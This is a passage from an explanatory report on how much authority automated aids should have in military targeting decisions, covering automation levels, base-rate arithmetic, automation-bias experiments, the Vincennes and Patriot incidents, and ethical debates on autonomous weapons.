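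This result is little evidence of how well neural networks would do the work, because the four questions don't cover how often a method gets the right answer, and Johnson and colleagues did not run the methods on data. They describe their scoring as subjective. Clustering scores two points more than neural networks on explainability, but it would still lead by three points to zero without that column. That remaining lead comes from the output and learning columns, where the scores depend on how the scorers imagined the function. Someone with a large collection of labelled images of hits and misses might have scored the learning column the other way round.

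Some of the matches are doubtful. The study assigns association to verifying the rules of engagement. Commanders write those rules, so a program does not need to discover them in data. If it searched past engagements for patterns, it would learn what crews usually did, including any times they broke the rules. Hand-written production rules would be a more natural choice.

The map also doesn't show who should decide. It assigns association both to passing on information about a target and to issuing the order to attack, though nobody would give a machine the same authority over both. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), the longer student report behind the study, reproduces a scale of levels of automation in its literature review, but the four questions don't use it. Johnson and colleagues say they want to support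 tactical decisions, not necessarily to replace the people who make them. They also acknowledge that choosing a method for each function separately assumes a particular design.

### Four functions, stage by stage

The four-stage scheme can take over where the map stops. The levels below are one reasonable allocation for a warship in peacetime, not any navy's policy:

| Function | Gather | Analyse | Choose | Act |
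|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a track | High | High | High, except after a close crossing | High |
| Rank threats | High | High | Medium: the operator can reorder | High |
| Verify the rules of engagement | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Issue the order | High | Medium | Low | High, once an officer has decided |

The machine can update tracks, because the work is fast and repetitive and a wrong position usually becomes apparent at the next radar sweep. After two aircraft cross, it should prompt the operator for help or show both identities as uncertain, because swapped labels can persist for the rest of the flight.

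Ranking threats needs a little more human control. The machine can reorder the display without permission, since the operator can undo this in a second. But a dangerous aircraft at the bottom of the list is harder to notice, so the operator needs a quick way to see why the machine ranked it there.

Checking that an attack complies with the rules of engagement takes both facts and judgement. A machine can check whether the aircraft is inside a zone, how many warnings the crew has sent and whether a target is on the no-strike list. It is much harder to write conditions for deciding whether a pilot's behaviour shows hostile intent. The reverse arrangement that Fitts's group suggested is attractive here. The machine could block an attack when a factual condition fails, but would not be allowed to approve one.

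For the order itself, the machine can do a lot without choosing. It can show the time left and the latest evidence, and after the officer decides it can send the command to the right weapon faster than a person could. In Soar, a designer could enforce the division with a prohibition:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE RULE
IF    a rule has proposed send-attack-order for a contact
AND   "approved by officer" is "no" for that contact
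THEN  prohibit send-attack-order
```

The designer would also need a rule that changes the entry back to "no" if the contact crosses another track after the approval. Otherwise the officer could approve an attack on one aircraft and the ship could fire at another.

### What should set the level

These choices are based on five criteria. The study's table of conditions covers time, risk and uncertainty, but not whether anyone can undo the result.

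The case for letting a machine decide is strongest when the *time available* is short, as with the Auto-Special setting on Aegis ships. But time is often short because of earlier delays. If a machine finds and tracks the aircraft a minute sooner, the officer may have enough time to decide.

Functions differ greatly in how easily their mistakes can be undone. The crew can correct a wrong ranking at once and apologise for a mistaken radio warning, but they have at most a few seconds to stop a missile.

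Deciding which tasks to give the machine requires weighing the harm of missing an enemy against the harm of attacking a harmless aircraft, and the balance depends on where the ship is and whether there is a war.

*The quality of the evidence* limits any decision-maker. A machine may combine weak evidence more consistently than a tired officer, but it cannot make a missing transponder reply less ambiguous. An adversary may also have produced the evidence to mislead.

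*The ability to detect failure* is easy to overlook because it depends on the crew as well as the machine. Somebody will probably notice a track disappearing if the machine drops it. But if the machine wrongly dismisses a distant aircraft that then flies away, nobody may ever find out, and the same mistake can recur for years.

It is safer for designers to let a very bad score on any one of these criteria cap the level of automation than to add up the scores, as the study did for its methods. In a total, a high score for speed would compensate for an irreversible mistake that nobody can detect.

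*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* reaches a similar position more formally. It holds that rational delegation depends on how closely the machine's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", the actions open to it. Trusting a machine with every kind of problem requires a nearly perfect match of values and complete trust in its beliefs, which are rarely available. Reach is often the easiest of the three to control. A machine that can only reorder a display does not need values as close to the captain's as one that can launch a missile.

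### Two hostile aircraft in a thousand

A base-rate calculation shows why the same aid can be good enough for one function and not for another. Suppose two of every 1,000 aircraft near a ship are hostile. The aid flags 95% of the hostile ones and 1% of the harmless ones:

```
WORKED EXAMPLE: 1,000 aircraft, 2 of them hostile

Hostile and flagged:     2 × 0.95    =   1.90
Harmless and flagged:    998 × 0.01  =   9.98
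All flagged:                            11.88

Flagged aircraft that are hostile:
1.90 / 11.88 = 16%
```

The crew gets about 12 flags and, as in the earlier example with one hostile aircraft in 1,000, about ten of them are false.

A 16% chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile is excellent for directing attention. It is about 80 times the 0.2% chance each aircraft had before the aid flagged it. If a proper check takes two minutes, the crew can check all the flagged aircraft in 24 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. On average they waste only about five checks for each hostile aircraft they find. The aid also misses one hostile aircraft in 20, so the crew still need to keep some watch on the unflagged aircraft.

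For authorising force, 16% is hopeless, because a crew that fired at every flagged aircraft would hit about five harmless ones for each enemy. More evidence helps. Suppose the crew radios each flagged aircraft, and 90% of hostile pilots but only 10% of harmless ones fail to answer:

```
Hostile, flagged and silent:    1.90 × 0.9  =  1.71
Harmless, flagged and silent:   9.98 × 0.1  =  1.00

1.71 / 2.71 = 63%
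```

More than a third of the silent aircraft are still harmless. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the two kinds of evidence fail independently. An electrical fault can disable an airliner's transponder and radio together, and the crew would then count one fault as two pieces of evidence.

The developer could try to improve the aid instead. If it still detected 95% of hostile aircraft, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless aircraft in 52,000 for 99% of flagged aircraft to be hostile. Measuring such a low rate would take several hundred thousand harmless tracks, preferably including some from the unusual flights that cause trouble, such as those with lost pilots or broken equipment.

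How often a flag is right depends heavily on the proportion of aircraft that are hostile. In a war in which 200 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, the original aid, unchanged, would flag 190 enemies and eight harmless aircraft, so 96% of its flags would be right. A crew that learned to trust it in wartime would be badly misled if they took it back to a busy civil air route. Even when 96% of flags are right, whether a machine may fire without a person's approval is also a moral and legal question.

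### Do people delegate to algorithms that decide as they do?

These calculations assume that somebody eventually learns which aircraft were hostile. Some military decisions have no correct answer to learn. For example, medics with too few supplies for too many casualties may disagree about whom to treat first even when they all know the facts. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people delegate such decisions more readily to an algorithm that shares their tendencies.

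DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by a human, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm aligned with a trusted person, without revealing which was which. The professionals would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), describes an alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust, which is a more demanding aim than increasing trust in the algorithm.

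The programme measures tendencies that it calls attributes, such as how far a medic favours members of his or her own unit, considers whether a casualty was to blame for the situation, or puts personal safety first. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains how the company's algorithm uses these attributes. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the chosen person's profile. Because the calculation makes the final choice, the algorithm is easy to adjust to a different medic, although errors in the ratings would carry through to the choice.

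*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports an early pilot study of 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made triage choices, then rated their trust in decision-makers that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices agreed. Removing explanations appeared to reduce trust more among people who disagreed with the algorithm, but the difference was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. The analysis therefore does not support the paper's claim that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the algorithm.

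The fullest results come from military medical staff. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the U.S. Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions made by algorithms set to a closely matching profile, by algorithms set to a very different one, and by an unaligned baseline algorithm.

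Closer alignment was weakly correlated with higher trust (about 0.22). By the usual rule of thumb, alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When forced to choose, participants preferred the aligned algorithm to the baseline 85% of the time. According to Kitware, 85% was DARPA's target for the second phase of the programme, up from 60% in the first. The high preference rate is compatible with the weak correlation, since a slight preference can decide a choice between two options quite consistently. McVay and colleagues do not report how often participants would have preferred a human, although DARPA's original plan included that comparison. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article from the same line of research, also finds that alignment predicts trust.

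Preferring one algorithm to another is different from wanting to delegate. In a non-military experiment, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could reject the AI's help, verify its answer or delegate fully. They delegated fully in only 12.2% of 392 trials. Even when they reported high trust, they kept control 79.3% of the time. A medic who prefers the aligned algorithm in a forced choice might still check its decisions if allowed to.

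A preference also does not show that the decisions are good. A medic who favours his own unit may like an algorithm that does the same, but the Geneva Conventions allow priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. In the Moment studies the match of values from the decision-theoretic argument, but not accuracy or reach. This limits its relevance to combat identification, where an aircraft is either hostile or not.

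British military medics took part in further trials in October 2025, but Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, had published no results by March 2026. Its news story *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says that participants learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. Hiding this separates the effect of alignment from people's feelings about machines, but medics in the field would know they were dealing with an AI. In the drone-crew experiment, people tended to ignore a teammate they merely believed was a program. A later trial could tell the medics which decision-maker is a program, let them make the decision themselves, and have independent doctors judge the treatment that follows.

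## How people perform when they supervise an automated aid

Leaving the decision to attack with an officer protects friendly aircraft only if the officer notices when the machine is wrong. In experiments, people often fail to notice, even when the correct information is on their screen.

### Why a supervisor may miss the machine's mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person no longer gets the practice that kept them good at the job, but taking over requires more skill than the daily work did because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly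 anything happens on it.

She described another difficulty that practice would not remove. If engineers automate a decision because the machine can make it faster and with more data, the supervisor cannot check it properly as it happens and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) studied which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with some automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, a watch officer might stay quick at the console but get worse at working out what an aircraft is doing.

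False alarms also weaken supervision. In the earlier example with two hostile aircraft in 1,000, only 16% of the aid's flags were right. James Bliss and colleagues found in a 1995 laboratory study that most people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. A crew that did this would check about two of its 12 flagged aircraft and would probably miss both enemies. Real crews have much stronger reasons than laboratory volunteers to check every alarm, but they may not have the time.

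### Following bad advice and missing what the aid omits

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, such as an officer firing at an airliner because the aid labels it hostile, and errors of omission, such as an officer overlooking an attacker because the aid raised no alert.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students carried out a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention, and the others watched without help. The aid was usually right, but the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed only 3%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation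 about two-thirds of the time.

The 41% covers only events that the aid missed, so it is not enough to judge whether the aid was worth having, but it does show that the students had largely stopped watching the gauges themselves. They were novices, but professionals make such errors too. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and others, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although the other engine indicators were normal.

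Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as machines take on more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and generally reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse and knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The experiments varied a good deal and few used military tasks, so this boundary is a useful but imprecise guide for designers.

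Supervisors can also become worse at catching an aid's mistakes when the aid is more accurate. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Trusting a very accurate aid is reasonable, and the total number of mistakes may still fall, but the supervisor is least prepared for those that remain.

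### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested how far 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each as their own country's or an adversary's. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether its advice was correct.

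People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it. These figures count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or created one, so they measure reliance rather than error. The study also had few people at the upper end of the range, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

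In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the pictures contained enough detail for participants to check the advice. Of the trials analysed, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and AI background, estimating rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

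They suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. During practice they got 77% correct, compared with 52% for the public and the 50% expected from guessing. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for this, but the groups also differed in nationality and the year of the test. An experiment that gave the training to only half of the cadets would be more convincing.

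The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. With nine equally likely experimental conditions, four of which involved AI advice, 702 people would complete about 1,560 AI-advised trials in total in the five easier rounds, and the analysis covers 1,592.

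Both experiments probably understate automation bias on a warship. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an aid's label may appear along with the contact. The cadets' good results also don't cover errors of omission, because nobody had to notice an aircraft that the adviser had failed to mention.

### Battle planning in the DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has tested planning tools with serving personnel in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first, described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, operators and software developers spent two weeks in April 2025 building prototypes together. In the third, that September, American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and one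 Air Force team. Their assigned problems included planning long-range attacks and finding new bases for aircraft.

In the official news release *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

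The release does not give the number of operators or plans, the scores of the weaker tools, or the method of judging validity. If the judges knew which plans came from a machine, for example, that could have influenced their scores.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most of the operators had experience only of air operations, and one enlisted participant with two years' training had never worked with electronic warfare. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted all of its data beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational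 use.

The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do in familiar work. But wars also produce unfamiliar problems, and a tool that retains every detail of a briefing could be very useful for those. One lieutenant said some of the output was about 80% of a solution, which she could build on.

The most serious omission, for anyone who expects people to supervise these tools, is how many bad plans the operators accepted and how many good ones they rejected. These numbers are hard to guess because the tools produce so many solutions. In DASH 2, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person reviewing 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Even if 97% were valid, about 180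 would not be. In practice, software would have to choose a few to display, and the supervisor would not see the rest.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Investigators in Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and sending a civil transponder reply. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had linked it to a transponder code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought this code probably came from a military aircraft at the airport, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airport's range.

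The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of a possible threat. Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the incident. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

According to the inquiry, Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude and transponder reply, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues state that Aegis correctly identified the airliner, and they treat the accident as an example of people rejecting an algorithm. By the inquiry's account, the crew had no correct identification to reject.

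The accident shows that accurate data may not reach the person who decides. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small read-out to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An aid that displayed "climbing" might have helped. But a single accident, studied in hindsight, cannot show that automatic identification would make fewer mistakes across all the ambiguous aircraft a ship meets.

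### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no valid transponder reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

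The board considered the classification criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not consult the wider air picture. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the fighter as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an automated aid's error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. With so many chances for error, even a very rare fault could be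 expected to kill someone.

These crews trusted automated classification too much, but the crew that fired on the Tornado did what it had been trained to do. Kahn and colleagues blame the organisation, rather than individual bias, when procedures require more trust in a machine than is warranted. We also cannot tell from the accidents how crews would have performed without automatic classification. A silent transponder and missing communications would have misled people too, and a slower crew might have let a real missile through.

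### Reviewing a target in three minutes

People reviewing targets on land may have less independent evidence than the Patriot crew had. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, follows an analyst who has to decide whether a man called Christo belongs to an enemy army. Software links him to a phone at a suspicious site, translates a text message that seems to mention a launch, and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten. The analyst, who cannot read the dialect and has three minutes to review the evidence, looks at some of Christo's social media posts, contacts and movements, skips the rest and confirms the score.

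Christo and the analyst are fictional. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, calls the story simplified but says that the technology is real and in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The story illustrates how a review can fail, but it is not evidence of how long real analysts take, how often they reject a score or how many civilians die as a result. Skitka's students had gauges they could trust, but almost everything Christo's analyst sees has already passed through another algorithm. A wrong translation would make the risk score look better supported, and more time would not help much unless the analyst could reach a translator.

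Public evidence about how people review AI recommendations in real operations is thin and contested. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests targets, said that people had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and argue that the results reflected the error levels commanders had chosen to accept. U.S. commanders insist that AI supports the kill chain and does not control it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now counters in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept the algorithms' recommendations without corroborating them. The experiments make her concern credible, but measuring the problem would require records of what each reviewer saw, changed and rejected.

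Such records may not exist. Airwars and *The Independent* separately investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a U.S. airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. A spokesperson now says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If so, it cannot compare the mistakes made with and without AI, or use its own records to show that human review works.

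### Which remedies work

Explanations can make people trust an aid more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped more when they made an answer much easier to check. An aid that displays "descending, no airfield ahead" should therefore show the altitude record and the map beside the claim, so the officer can verify it at a glance.

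Designers can also make the officer reach a judgement before the system shows its advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar interruptions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least. On a warship, the extra step would suit a slow, distant contact better than an incoming missile.

A 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gives some support for confidence displays. Pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft, and those who saw its confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the display has to be informative. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but that adviser was no more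 likely to be right in the experiment.

Training helps with some errors more than others. In a 2008 study by J. Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced an aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews also did no better than individuals, so adding a second officer who watches the same display may achieve little. Having that officer periodically examine aircraft the aid has not flagged would be more useful.

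Giving the machine a smaller part in the decision is one of the best-supported approaches. In a 1990 aircraft identification experiment, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury gave people either information about an aircraft's status or a recommendation about what to do. Both helped when they were correct, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. This agrees with Onnasch's boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. However, people who get only information lose some of the speed and routine accuracy that a good recommendation provides.

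Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, therefore propose varying the amount of automation, so that people weigh the options when they have time and the machine does more when they do not. They base this proposal on analysis, not on an experiment with crews. The machine would also handle the hardest moments, so crews would need to practise those in simulators to be able to cope when it fails.

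A navy could test how well its crews supervise an automated aid by planting mistakes in the aid's output during exercises. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test and train their screeners. Instructors could have the aid mislabel some aircraft and ignore others, then record how many of each the crew catches and how long it takes. The crew should not know when to expect mistakes, and instructors should keep them rare, because people who see one every ten minutes will be far more alert than a crew whose aid has been right for a month.

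## The arguments over which decisions must stay with people

The dispute is about delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision within set limits without a person approving each instance. Instructors can plant mistakes in an aid's output and count how many the crew catches. But whether a navy should let the machine fire without asking the crew also depends on who answers for a wrongful death, and on whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone.

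### The case for delegating more

The simplest argument is about time. Suppose a missile flying just above the waves comes over a warship's radar horizon 27 kilometres away:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: time until impact

Slower missile, 300 m/s:   27,000 / 300 = 90 s
Faster missile, 900 m/s:   27,000 / 900 = 30 s
```

The ship's interceptor needs some of those seconds to launch and reach the missile. In the simulation by Ozkan and colleagues, a cautious decision-maker can take 30 seconds over one judgement, so a crew that had to approve every shot might never fire at the faster missile. Johnson and colleagues would let the machine do more when time is this short, but they also warn that the failures of AI systems may be hard to predict, detect and prevent.

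The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects machines to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though not to be perfect. He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until there is stronger evidence about its target. It has no fear or anger, and it can combine information from more sources in less time. It could also monitor the people it works with and report their violations. Arkin mentions the USS Vincennes as a possible case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks designers can build machines without this weakness.

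His evidence about people comes from a 2006 report by the U.S. Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

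These figures are a good reason to compare machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones, but they do not show how machines would behave. Arkin lists large unsolved problems, including how to put the laws of war into a form a machine can reason with and how to distinguish combatants from civilians. His point about self-sacrifice also applies poorly to a warship. A robot with nobody aboard can risk waiting, but a ship's missile defences exist to protect the crew. A lack of emotion does not prevent misidentification either. In 2003, the Patriot system's software classified a British Tornado as a missile.

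*Crimes of Dispassion* disputes the idea that unemotional killing is more humane. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because authorisation and routine wear away moral restraint. If that is right, comparing a robot with a soldier misses the harm to the institution that sends the robot.

### The case for a fixed limit

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it, and finds no satisfactory answer.

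The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will do things they could not foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the machine out, as an artillery officer does when firing a shell that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the machine chooses its own, the less the officer controls whom it kills. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. He compares the machine with a child soldier, who is too independent for an adult to control fully but too immature to be blamed.

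Sparrow considers this a reason not to use such weapons at all. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead cannot learn who decided to kill them or why. Making the machine more accurate does not answer this argument, because the machine in his example hit exactly what it aimed at.

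In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that particular use legal and moral. He thinks the laws of war require interpretation that no calculation can replace. For example, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three tests: the act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and it must be meant to help one side against the other. Applying those tests to a man loading boxes onto a truck takes some understanding of what he is trying to do and for whom.

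Asaro separates whether a machine could answer such questions correctly from whether it should be the one to answer them. His argument on the first question is partly dated, because he wrote that no known program could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives, and language models now discuss such conflicts fluently. That fluency does not prove sound judgement in combat. His moral claim does not depend on the technology, because he would not accept a machine in place of a person on matters of human rights, however well it performed.

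Others make the same argument in terms of dignity. Christof Heyns (2017), a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, focuses on what he calls the "critical functions" of choosing the target and releasing force, which an autonomous weapon's computer performs after a person has activated the weapon. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him as calling the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", although he was writing about law enforcement, not war. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms reduce people to data points.

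Many accepted weapons also kill without anyone considering the victims as individuals. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow acknowledges that an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates does not know whom she will kill. He therefore rests much of his case on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and he argues that most people see killing by robot in a similar way. A reply, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow's argument explains why people find autonomous weapons disturbing, but it makes the objection depend on public attitudes that could change as the weapons become familiar.

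### The case for dividing decisions by kind

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machines can take over much of the prediction in a decision but people have to supply the judgement, so AI does not simply substitute for a human decision-maker. A Georgia Tech summary of their account divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made statistical prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and both may be scarce in war.

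The choice about an unidentified aircraft illustrates the division:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: one prediction, two decisions

p = probability that the aircraft is hostile
H = harm of attacking a harmless aircraft
M = harm of sparing a hostile one

Attacking does less expected harm if
(1 − p) × H < p × M,  that is,  if p > H / (H + M)

Peacetime, near an air route:  H = 10, M = 1
Threshold = 10 / 11 = 91%

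War, no civil flights:         H = 1, M = 2
Threshold = 1 / 3 = 33%
```

If the aid estimates a 63% chance that the aircraft is hostile, the crew should hold fire in the first case but might attack in the second. The radar data may help estimate that probability, but they cannot determine how bad it would be to kill a planeload of passengers. Rules of engagement may also forbid an attack regardless of the calculation.

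In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) argues that prediction and judgement are hard to separate in practice. The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's description of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orientation, in which people use their experience and culture to make sense of what they observe. A machine that filters and ranks the observations has already done some of that interpretation for them. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who points out that a machine has power over people's thinking if it chooses what they see without disclosing what it left out.

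In the aircraft example, an aid that displays "hostile" in place of "63%" has already applied a threshold based on somebody's values for H and M, which the officer may not know. A designer can reduce the problem by displaying the probability and having the commander set the threshold, but time pressure and automation bias will still make the officer more likely to accept whatever the screen shows.

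Johnson also argues that restricting AI to small tactical decisions would not contain its effects, since tactical decisions can have strategic consequences. The Vincennes is a good example, because a decision aboard one ship about a single contact killed 290 people. Johnson's article is theoretical, and some of its statements about what machines cannot do are more sweeping than its evidence supports, but the argument that tactical and strategic decisions blur together does not depend on them.

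David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, drew a similar line in June 2026. He told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. In his view, the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This is a better standard than who presses the button because, if Johnson is right, an aid that selects which few targets an officer considers could control much of the outcome while officially only supporting the officer.

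### Setting limits in advance

When a machine is allowed to act within set limits, safety depends on those limits. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan propose a component that checks every lethal action before the machine carries it out. If the action is outside the permitted set, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so it can replan, and shows the human operator which constraint the action might have violated. Soar's "prohibit" preference could block an action in much the same way.

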